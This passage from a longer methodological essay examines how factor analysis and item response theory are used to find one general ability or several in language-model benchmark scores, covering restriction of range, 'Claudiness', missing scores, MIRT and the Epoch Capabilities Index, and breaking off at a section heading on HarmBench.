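Kearns attributes the dominant factor in raw scores largely to model size. The factor disappears in his preferred model, which combines the transformation with an explicit effect of size, but the transformation alone was enough to remove it. The 41–37–14 split comes from a version without a size term, and adding the term hardly changed the percentages. Size does explain part of what the benchmarks have in common. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64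 to 0.48. Most of the shared variation remained, so the general factor in these data cannot reflect only the number of parameters.

### Deciding how many factors are real

Every score matrix yields as many components as it has benchmarks, and most of them are noise. Analysts need a rule for how many to keep, and the popular rules give different answers.

Maimon and colleagues combined their 85% threshold with Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that explains more variance than one average benchmark. The rule is lenient for a matrix of 60 models and 44 tasks, because a table of random numbers of that size would yield more than a dozen components that pass. They also offer better evidence. When they removed 30% of the models at random, every factor stayed less than 14 degrees from the original, and leaving out any single task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. Fitting fewer than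 eight factors merged some of the weaker ones.

Parallel analysis is stricter. It keeps only the components that are larger than those from randomly generated or shuffled data of the same shape. The result depends heavily on the number of models. In Krakauer's matrix of 19 models and five benchmarks, a second component would need to explain about 30% of the variance to pass. The first explained 90%, so no second component could have passed, whether or not a second ability exists. With 4,395 models, chance produces much weaker patterns, and Kearns was able to keep five factors using parallel analysis.

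A retained factor also has to fit the data. Ilić and Gignac began with a theory of human intelligence and expected four abilities under a general one: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. That model produced impossible estimates, including negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but models with one and two factors both fit poorly. Their final model has a general factor, a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. They adjusted it using the same data they used to judge its fit, so it needs to be confirmed on other data. Burnell's three-factor model also fit poorly by the usual standards, as the authors expected with so few AI models, though a second, Bayesian method grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

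### The choice of benchmarks

A factor analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks test, and it tends to find a separate factor wherever several benchmarks are similar. Burnell's language-modelling factor comes mainly from four tasks, three of which measure next-word prediction directly. Most later benchmark collections have no such tasks, so analysing them could not have revealed this factor.

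Similar tests can inflate a general factor in the same way. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used come from MMLU, and their three knowledge scores correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. The average correlation across all 12 tests is 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 typically when people take cognitive tests. Ilić and Gignac accept that their tests cover a narrow range, omitting abilities such as spatial ability, and that this may have inflated the general factor. But they note that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range probably doesn't fully explain the high correlations. The tests' length probably also contributes, because a median of 300 questions leaves little measurement error to weaken the correlations.

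In Krakauer's data, the first component explains 90% of the variance in scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA). It explains 62% after MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is added. Only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks, so the sample changed along with the tests. Among these nine, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro is 0.04, so a model's knowledge score barely helps predict its programming score.

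Epoch AI's first component explains only about half the variance in a more varied collection of benchmarks, which includes vision tests, games and agent tasks. The component still looks like general capability, because its weights are all positive and the 12 largest range only from 0.19 to 0.30.

### The choice of models

The spread of the models can change the percentage even more than the choice of benchmarks. Suppose that eight benchmarks each measure an overall strength, which they share, and an ability of their own that has nothing to do with the other seven. Each of these separate abilities has a variance of 1 among the models. If the sample runs from very weak to very strong models, the shared part might have a variance of 4. The correlation between any two benchmarks is the shared variance divided by the total:

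r = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

If eight benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 7r)/8, which is 82.5% when r = 0.8. Another sample might contain only models of about equal strength, so that the shared part of their scores has a variance of only 0.25.

| | Weak to strong models | Models of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 4 | 0.25 |
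| Variance of each separate ability | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between benchmarks, r | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First component's share, (1 + 7r)/8 | 82.5% | 30% |

The separate abilities are identical in both samples, which differ only in how widely the models vary in overall strength. Psychologists call this effect restriction of range. It explains why a factor can explain a high share of the variance even when there are large differences between the models a buyer might be choosing among.

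The figure doesn't measure forecasting error either. If one unit in the example is five percentage points, a forecaster who knew every model's overall strength exactly would still typically miss a benchmark score by about five points in either sample. An error that size hardly matters when comparing models 40 points apart, but it can affect which of two models of nearly equal strength looks better.

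Samples of language models tend to resemble the first column, because they cover several years of rapid improvement. Epoch AI later found that the median rank correlation among 15 benchmarks was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, so a mathematics score predicts a coding score nearly as well as it predicts another mathematics score. But Epoch warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover long periods with few models, since models released years apart differ on almost everything. Epoch says this partly explains some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ.

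Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations among the five benchmarks remained positive, so general improvement over time does not fully explain why the scores are correlated.

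Krakauer also found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He interprets the drop as real divergence as developers began to specialise. He argues that a general rise over time cannot explain it because each period is so short.

The range example suggests that the fall from 92% to 77% could also reflect a narrower range of overall strength among the models. With five equally correlated benchmarks, 92% implies r = 0.90 and 77% implies r = 0.71. If the variance of the separate abilities stayed at 1, the shared variance would have fallen from 9 to about 2.5, which means the standard deviation of overall strength would have fallen by only about half. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models near the top of a test have less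 room to differ. Seven models per period are too few to decide between specialisation and a narrower range. The further fall to 64% after September 2024, on four benchmarks, comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats the second factor there as unconfirmed.

His other evidence for specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, after he subtracted the first component from the scores. He concludes that gains in one capability come at the expense of another. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left over for each model must add up to nearly zero. If the leftovers on each benchmark vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like, so the average cannot be evidence of trade-offs. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH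 and GPQA Diamond still rise together after the subtraction, as do GSM8K and HumanEval.

A few unusual models can also shape a factor. On Burnell's reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.58 and 3.11, and the next-highest model scores 1.04. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. In this sample, the factor mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27, though it may well represent reasoning.

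### "Claudiness"

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is similar, and is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer), and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its negative weights are on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The author first described the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said it described Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five highest-scoring models on the component are all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

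Epoch's name for this component, "Claudiness", is more candid than most factor names. The component may only reflect what one company worked on during a certain period, whereas a label such as "agentic ability" would have suggested a skill that any model might have. The component might not appear at all in a sample with no Anthropic models.

Epoch's post describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent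 world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A general factor should predict performance even on tasks that no developer has thought about if it comes from a deep common ability, but only on tasks that developers care about if it comes from broad investment. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, also follow the general factor. Outsiders would find it hard to choose such a benchmark, though, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

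### Missing scores

Few models have scores on every benchmark, and the usual ways of handling missing scores all affect the result. Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's full matrix contain a score. GPT-2 has no GPQA score because GPQA didn't exist at the time, and developers have mostly stopped reporting HellaSwag for new models. Krakauer kept the five main benchmarks and dropped every model missing a score on any of them, which reduced the data from 39 models and 14 benchmarks to 19 models and five benchmarks. The benchmarks that remain after this kind of filtering are those that many developers reported for several years, so new kinds of task are excluded first.

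Epoch AI instead estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones the most weight. This keeps more benchmarks in the analysis, but an estimate from similar models cannot show how a model differs from them. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, the method will fill its gaps with their results, and the family will look more uniform than it is. Some of the second component could come from this. Ruan and colleagues filled gaps using the first component, which directly favours a general factor, but they had too few gaps for this to make much difference.

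### Questions and averages

All the studies in the table treat the average score on a benchmark, or on one of its parts, as the basic unit. How finely they divide the benchmarks affects the results. Ruan's and Cai's groups both used BIG-Bench Hard as a single average, but Kearns analyzed 19 of its parts separately and found five factors among them using parallel analysis. Correlations between the parts ranged from 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling the attributes of listed objects, down to 0.11, between judging sports statements and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

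Averaging also makes the general factor look stronger than it is for any single question. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's result on each question is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 1 and a question-specific part with a variance of 9. Results on two questions then correlate at only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. In an average of 100 such questions, the question-specific parts mostly cancel, leaving a variance of 0.09, so two averages over different questions correlate at 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92. A factor analysis of the averages would find an almost perfect general factor, even though general ability explains only a tenth of the variation on any one question.

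*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a three-factor model to individual questions from several benchmarks rather than to overall benchmark scores. It labels the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The questions that load most strongly on them come largely from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively, so it is hard to tell whether each factor represents an ability or the format and style of one benchmark's questions.

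### Dependence on the population of models

These results give considerable support to Zhou and colleagues' objection to "populational" measures. A factor that explains 80% of the variance in one collection of models may explain 30% in another, or disappear, even though no individual model has changed.

In human psychology, researchers answer this objection by sampling from a defined population. Kearns doubts that language models form such a population. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of available models changes within months, and known design choices such as size affect nearly every score. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping texts and that laboratories train with the best-known benchmarks in mind, so correlations between scores could come from shared data or shared targets rather than a shared ability.

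What counts as one model is unclear. Many of the 3,862 entries that Ilić and Gignac downloaded were slight variations on others. They cut the list to 591, partly by removing models of the same size with similar names. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Defenders of a general score can reply that forecasting only requires that the models that lead on today's benchmarks also tend to lead on the next one, whatever the reason, even if the factor doesn't hold for all possible models. So far the leaders mostly have stayed ahead, as Epoch's median correlation of 0.68 between fields illustrates. The weights of the general component have also been fairly steady. On four benchmarks, each weight in Krakauer's analysis stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 as he added models in order of release. On five benchmarks, adding the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 turned the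 component by 6.4 degrees, which he calls "the most consequential result" after the spectrum proved too noisy to interpret. But two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so both versions would rank models almost identically.

Maimon and colleagues show that several factors can also support practical forecasts. They left out each of their 44 tasks in turn, ran 12 varied models on it, and used the eight factors to predict how the other 48 models would score. For tasks that resembled others in the collection, predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.85 on average. Errors were larger for tasks unlike the rest, such as bAbI, a set of short deduction puzzles. These results do not show how well a single factor would have predicted the same scores.

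A general score can reliably separate a leading model from one released three years earlier, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two leading models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* calculates an uncertainty interval for each model's rank on each of the paper's three factors. The intervals for the five highest-scoring models on each factor all include first place, and many span dozens or even hundreds of positions.

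### Small components and single tasks

Variance explained is an average over the benchmarks in the matrix, so it can be high even if the component explains none of the variance in one of them. With ten rescaled benchmarks, a component that explains 90% of the total might explain 90% of the variance in each, or all of it in nine and none in the tenth. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten loadings on the single factor are high, at above 0.76. The share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains is the square of its loading, so a loading of 0.76 would still leave 42% unexplained.

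A new task can also depend on the components in different proportions from the old benchmarks. Suppose that the first component has a variance of 90 among the models and the second a variance of 2, and that scores on a new task equal 0.2 times the first plus 3 times the second. Because variance grows with the square of the weight, the first component contributes 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 to the variance on the new task and the second contributes 9 × 2 = 18. The second component therefore accounts for 83% of the variance on this task, and an analyst who had discarded it because it looked negligible in the original matrix could predict at most the remaining 17%.

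In Burnell and colleagues' results, GPT-3-ada and InstructGPT-text-ada-001 are the same size, but OpenAI trained the second to follow instructions. They score almost the same on comprehension (−2.22 and −2.02) and reasoning (−0.57 and −0.54). On language modelling, GPT-3-ada scores −0.51 and the instruction-tuned model scores −4.00, by far the lowest of all 29 models. Across the whole sample, instruction tuning is associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. Comparing these two models only on comprehension and reasoning would not show how much they differ at estimating the probability of ordinary text.

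## How item response models represent one ability or several

Item response theory (IRT) starts from individual answers rather than the benchmark averages that factor analyses usually use. Psychologists developed it for educational tests, and large school surveys such as PISA still use it. It gives the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly, based on the test taker's ability and a few properties of the item. In AI evaluation, the test takers are language models.

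### One ability

The simplest formula, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one ability θ for each model and one difficulty b for each item:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) reverses the logit and turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model of ability 1.5 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0.5 (σ(1) ≈ 0.73) and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.5.

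A weaker model with an ability of 0.5 has chances of 50% and 12% on the same two items. The stronger model's odds (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are 2.7 times the weaker model's on both items, because difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that evaluators can therefore compare models that answered different items, as long as the formula fits the data.

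Under this formula, the number of correct answers contains everything the test reveals about a model's ability, so it doesn't matter which items the model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that people who report average accuracy as a measure of ability implicitly assume this. An average can still describe performance on a particular test without this assumption.

The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

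P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination is how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. One item in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a discrimination of about 2.45. A model with ability half a unit above the item's difficulty would have a 77% chance of answering it correctly, and a model half a unit below would have a 23% chance. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, so the models' answers would be weak evidence of which is better. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination items had the wrong answer marked as correct.

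A three-parameter formula adds a floor for guessing. On a question with four options the floor is about 25%, so a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly before guessing is counted has a 62.5% chance overall (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three formulas to language models' answers, separately for 53 combinations of test, language and subject.

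Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Analysts usually set the average ability in their sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average model in that sample. That number would fall if the analyst added many stronger models, so Zhou and colleagues' objection to "populational" measures applies to these abilities too.

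### Several abilities

If one model has a higher θ than another, all three formulas give it the better chance on every item. They can't represent a pair such as CodeLlama-7B and Llama-2-70B, where the smaller model is better at programming and much worse at common sense. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each model several abilities, and each item has a loading for each of them in place of a single discrimination:

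P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

The number d is higher for easier items. With only one ability, this is the two-parameter formula again, with d = −ab.

MIRT is closely related to factor analysis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, show how to derive MIRT from a factor model by assuming that the factor model produces a hidden continuous score for each answer, and that the answer is right whenever this score is above zero.

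A maths problem written in Persian might have a loading of 1 on mathematics, a loading of 1 on Persian, and d = 0. If a specialist model has a mathematics ability of 3 and a Persian ability of −2, its chance of solving the problem is σ(3 − 2) = σ(1) = 73%.

### Whether a strength can offset a weakness

A model with an ability of 0.5 in both mathematics and Persian also has a 73% chance of solving this problem. The formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. This seems wrong for a model that can barely read the question, however good it is at mathematics.

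A noncompensatory formula requires every ability to be sufficient. One common version multiplies a separate probability for each requirement:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

With both difficulties set to −1.3, this gives the all-rounder almost the same chance as before but cuts the specialist's by more than half.

| Model | Mathematics | Persian | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
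| All-rounder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 74% |
| Specialist | 3 | −2 | 73% | 33% |
| Specialist after more maths training | 4 | −2 | 88% | 33% |

Under the noncompensatory rule, greater mathematical ability cannot raise the specialist's chance of success above 33%, its chance of coping with the Persian. Rules like this still allow a small trade-off between abilities when neither is far above what the item needs, and psychometricians often call them "partially compensatory", the term used in the software tutorial *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*.

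Chen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, the DINA model, in which each skill is either present or absent. A test taker with all the required skills succeeds except for occasional slips, and one who lacks even one of them can only guess. If guesses are correct 10% of the time, a model that lacks only Persian has the same 10% chance as a model that lacks both skills. The toy case in the ADeLe preprint is also noncompensatory, because a shortfall on one ability is enough to predict failure.

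Neither rule suits every task. A model that is bad at arithmetic may solve a calculation by writing a short program, so its programming ability compensates for its weak arithmetic. More general formulas include terms for combinations of abilities and can represent either rule, so in principle researchers can use the data to determine which rule fits a task.

The data may not show which rule is correct. The two rules make similar predictions for models with even abilities, so an analyst can only tell them apart by testing models that are strong in some abilities and weak in others. Such models are probably rare, because most benchmark scores rise together. An analyst could therefore pick the wrong rule, lose very little accuracy on existing models, and then badly overestimate a new model that is excellent at one part of a task and poor at another.

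### Choosing and naming the axes

In the compensatory formula, abilities affect the prediction only through a weighted sum, and many different sets of abilities and loadings produce the same sums. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the specialist's abilities in mathematics and Persian with its overall level and how much better it is at mathematics than at Persian.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
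|---|---|---|
| Specialist's abilities | 3 and −2 | 0.71 and 3.54 |
| Loadings of the maths problem in Persian | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |
| Weighted sum for that problem | 1 | 1 |
| Loadings of a maths problem in English | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Weighted sum for that problem | 3 | 3 |

The two versions make identical predictions for every model and every item, so, as in factor analysis, we can't use fit to choose between them. Rotating the axes would change the predictions of the noncompensatory product, however, because each ability goes through its own curve before the multiplication.

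In an exploratory analysis, every item can load on every ability, and the analyst then rotates the axes to make them easier to name. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) apply exploratory MIRT to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They call the axes "rotationally ambiguous" and use them mainly to test whether one dimension is enough, without trying to interpret them.

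In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which items need which abilities and sets all the other loadings to zero. Psychometricians record these decisions in a table of ones and zeros called a Q-matrix. With enough zeros in the right places, only one orientation of the axes is possible. For example, specifying that the English maths problem doesn't require Persian rules out the rotated axes above, because they give that problem a second loading of 0.71.

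Setting some loadings to zero fixes the axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they are named correctly. Stewart and colleagues tried two confirmatory models, one grouping the HarmBench items by the form of the request (direct, embedded in a longer scenario, or asking for copyrighted text) and the other by seven kinds of harm. The two predicted held-out answers about equally well. They also suspect that results on the copyright items depend much more on which texts a model has memorised than on its willingness to refuse. If so, naming that axis "refusal of copyright requests" would be misleading even if the item response model fit well.

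Evidence that an axis measures the ability it is named for has to come from something other than the item response model's fit. A developer could train an AI model on more Persian text and check whether its position on the "Persian" axis rises while its position on the "mathematics" axis stays the same. Another check is to write new items that each need only one of the abilities and see whether they load on the axis named for that ability.

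### One general ability and several specific ones

The bifactor model takes a middle position. Each item depends on a general ability, G, and on one specific ability, S, which it shares only with items of the same kind:

P(correct) = σ(a_G θ_G + a_S θ_S + d)

Federiakin and Wilson, in *Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model*, describe bifactor models as a common choice for measuring composite qualities. Ilić and Gignac's final model has a similar structure but uses test scores instead of individual answers.

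Suppose a mathematics item has a general loading of 1.2, a specific loading of 0.8 and d = −0.6. If a model has a general ability of 2 and a specific mathematics ability of −1, its chance of answering correctly is σ(2.4 − 0.8 − 0.6) = σ(1) = 73%. For a second model, with a general ability of 0 and a specific ability of 0.5, the chance is σ(−0.2) = 45%. Ranking the two models in mathematics by their specific abilities would therefore put them in the wrong order. In the usual version, where the general and specific abilities are uncorrelated, a specific ability measures how far a model departs from the performance expected from its general ability.

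Both positions are special cases of this formula. The model has only a general ability if all the specific loadings are zero, and only specific abilities if all the general loadings are zero. An analyst can therefore drop the specific abilities and measure how much worse the predictions become.

### Many items, few models

Unlike school tests, which typically have many more pupils than questions, AI benchmarks often have many more questions than models. Stewart and colleagues had 398 usable HarmBench items and 81 models. With one ability, the two-parameter formula has two numbers for each item and one for each model, 877 in total. With ten abilities, each item has ten loadings and a value for d, and the analyst has to estimate all 11 from the 81 models' answers to that item.

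Estimates from so few answers are noisy. If half of the 81 models pass an item, the 95% margin of error on its pass rate is about 11 percentage points. If 77 pass, the estimate of the item's discrimination depends on which four failed. Those four might have something in common by chance, and an extra ability could then overfit by accounting for their failure without helping to predict anything else.

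Analysts reduce this problem with priors, which are assumptions that pull each estimate towards a typical value unless the data strongly support a different one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* uses bell-shaped priors for this reason. Hofmann and colleagues, who had 102 models, also tried multidimensional formulas but returned to one ability per benchmark because it gave better results.

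The HarmBench analysis measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69. On held-out answers, log-loss stayed between 0.28 and 0.29 for every exploratory version from two abilities to ten, so the eight extra abilities neither helped nor hurt the predictions noticeably. The paper's figures for the Akaike information criterion imply that the fit to the training answers barely changed either.

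In the same analysis, the two-parameter formula with a single ability had a held-out log-loss of 0.470, worse than the one-parameter formula's 0.330. The cause is probably the fitting procedure rather than overfitting to noisy discriminations. An overfitted formula does well on its own training data, but the paper's figures imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter formula. That formula includes the one-parameter version as a special case, with equal discriminations, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The 0.470 is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether more abilities help, and the paper's main comparison sensibly uses the three-parameter formula, which had a log-loss of 0.322.

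The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Of the 81 models in the HarmBench data, 32 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from the same developer share training methods. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 open models, but only 869 were distinct, and they covered just 50 combinations of base family and size.

Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for estimating items. They split the models at random into two groups of 500, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions in each group, and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of estimates. That is good evidence that the difficulties are stable for models like these. But a random split puts models from the same family in both groups, so it can't show whether the difficulties would hold for a new family. Assigning each family to only one group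 would be a harder test.

IRT normally assumes local independence, which means that once an AI model's abilities are known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. Related items, such as two paraphrases of one question or several questions about one passage, break this assumption. The link between their results can be mistaken for an additional ability, and it makes the estimates seem more certain than they are.

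Evaluators can give a language model the same item hundreds of times and get a fresh answer each time, whereas a human test taker would remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that evaluators can use these repeated answers to estimate a model's chance of success on an item directly. Repetition reduces the noise in each model's result, but it doesn't increase the number of independent models.

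### Items that no model has answered

Once an analyst knows the items' difficulties and discriminations, they can use the formula to estimate a new model's ability from its answers to some of the items. Hofmann and colleagues choose each item to suit the model's estimated ability. On MMLU, this method gave steadier and more valid results than random selection did with fifty times as many items.

A new item has no difficulty estimate, because that estimate comes from models' answers and no model has answered it yet. The analyst could assume an average difficulty, but then a given model would have the same predicted chance of success on every new item, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Adding abilities doesn't help, because the new item's loadings are also unknown. Chen and colleagues compare MIRT to recommendation systems that predict how a viewer will rate a film from other viewers' ratings. Such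 a system has no basis for predicting ratings of a film that nobody has rated.

Some tests of IRT don't reveal this limitation. Stewart and colleagues held out a random fifth of all answers, so for a typical held-out answer, they had already fitted the formula to about 65 other models' answers to the same item. Their log-loss figures measure how well MIRT predicts missing answers to items already in the data, not answers to new items.

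The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, solves the problem by calculating difficulty from features of the item:

b = η₀ + η₁q₁ + η₂q₂ + …

Each q is a rating of one feature, such as the number of reasoning steps, and each η is the amount that one more point on that rating adds to the difficulty. The analyst estimates the η values from items that models have already answered. Suppose the result is

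b = −3 + 0.8 × (reasoning steps) + 0.5 × (rarity of the knowledge needed)

A new item with four steps and a rarity of 2 then has a predicted difficulty of −3 + 3.2 + 1 = 1.2. A model with an ability of 1.4 has a σ(1.4 − 1.2) = σ(0.2) ≈ 55% chance of answering it correctly, even though no model has been tested on it. The method also helps when few models are available, because it estimates three numbers instead of a separate difficulty for every item.

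The approach depends on how well the features predict difficulty. Fischer's original version assumes they predict it perfectly, so two items with the same ratings must be equally hard. Later versions add an error term. Paquin and Jain applied one to MMLU, using nine features that software can extract from a question's text, including the depth of its reasoning, the rarity of its words and the share of named entities. Together, these explained only 3.6% of the variance in difficulty.

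The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the true difficulty of the invented item above could easily be anywhere from −1.0 to 3.4. The model's chance of answering it correctly could then be anywhere from 92% to 12%, which would make the forecast of 55% almost useless.

Paquin and Jain argue that no method could do much better from the text alone. They estimate the ceiling with a small language model that reads the whole question and its answer options, which predicts about 13% of the variance. But the ceiling must be higher, because a question's subject predicts slightly more than that by itself, and the two together predict 16%. Ratings by a much stronger model, or by people who understand the question, might also capture things that word counts and grammar miss.

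The linear logistic test model still gives each language model only one ability, so two models with the same θ have the same predicted chance of success on every new item, whatever it requires. Using a profile of several abilities requires ratings that give a separate difficulty for each one. For example, ratings of how much mathematics and how much Persian a new problem requires could supply b₁ and b₂ in the noncompensatory formula. The specialist's 33% would then be a forecast for a problem that no model had tried. The 18 demand scales in ADeLe are ratings of this kind.

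## Item response studies that compare one ability with several

Few studies of language models have used held-out results to compare item response formulas that have one ability with those that have several. The gains they report from extra abilities range from large to almost nothing.

### Putting every model on one scale

The best-known single ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind it. They apply a two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

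score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted all of them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large parameter values.

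The method has to estimate model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together because each estimate depends on the other. Suppose an older model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a newer model has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the two models are, and each model's results then help to estimate the difficulty of the benchmark that only it has taken. With enough such overlaps, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

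To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The original GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The formula therefore gives them scores of σ(1.60) = 83% and σ(2.65) = 93% on WinoGrande. The published index uses the same method with a larger scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 150.

The formula reproduces scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81, but it was fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues ran a better test using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Using about 60% of the models with a known time horizon, they fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the other 40% and got an R² of 0.85. When they repeated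 this with single benchmarks in place of the combined capability, the median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

One number based on many benchmarks predicted an outside measure better than most single benchmarks did. The test didn't include a version with two abilities, so it can't show whether a second ability would have improved the prediction. The errors in the fit suggest that it might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This resembles the "Claudiness" component, and the researchers treat it as weak evidence that developers specialise. They accept that a single number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose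 one mainly for simplicity.

The scale is also least reliable for the newest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores look much the same whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. The researchers think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high.

### One scale for each benchmark

Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive testing method, Fluid Benchmarking, also measures one ability at a time, but on a separate scale for each of six benchmarks. The researchers estimated item difficulties and discriminations from 102 models, leaving out six test models and others from the same families. They then followed those six through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each.

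The validity test uses a model's result on one benchmark, such as HellaSwag, to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability, such as WinoGrande. The table gives the average error in rank.

| Items per benchmark | Accuracy on random items | Ability from random items | Ability from adaptively chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

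An ability estimate from 50 well-chosen items had an error of 8.8, slightly lower than the 9.1 for accuracy on the full benchmarks. So much of the gain from IRT requires estimating only one ability, since the formula gives less weight to items that separate models poorly. However, the evidence comes from only six training runs, and successive versions of one model are very similar.

In 2024, Kipnis and colleagues released metabench, an earlier method that also used IRT to shorten benchmarks. Its results suggested that one ability could summarise a model's performance on all of them. In the Fluid Benchmarking comparison, metabench had almost the same rank error as adaptive testing with the same number of items (8.7 against 8.6), but its scores fluctuated about three times as much from one saved version of a model to the next.

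Hofmann and colleagues tried metabench's idea of using one scale for all six benchmarks, and validity fell substantially. For example, the open model Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful during training and its TruthfulQA score falls, but the combined scale showed its ability rising because it effectively emphasised the TruthfulQA items that follow the general trend.

They also tried modelling two to five abilities within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement even in fit. This counts against splitting a single benchmark into several abilities, but it hardly supports a single general score, because each model still has a profile of six scores on separate scales.

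### A large gain on HarmBench

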